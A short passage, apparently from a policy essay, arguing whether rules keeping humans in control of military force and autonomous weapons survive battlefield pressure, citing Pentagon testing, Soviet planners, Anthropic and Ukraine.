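The record supports the capability view more than the rules view on whether rules weaken as they become more burdensome. Most of the limits that armed forces have kept put them at little disadvantage, and the Pentagon has already weakened testing, which is a much smaller burden than losing a battle. The tenets and the test office were also weakened before any public case of their keeping a useful weapon out of service.

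Anthropic and the Soviet planners provide the best evidence that the limits can hold under military pressure, since both kept people in the decision when leaving them out would have been easier. But both also doubted the machines, so neither case shows what they would have done with reliable ones.

The requirement that a human answer for each use of force will probably survive, because one commander can meet it by giving a very broad order. A rule requiring a person to approve each target would be much harder to keep in an army that had a well-tested autonomous weapon, had lost its communications and was losing the battle. Ukraine has come closest to that situation, but it had no such rule.
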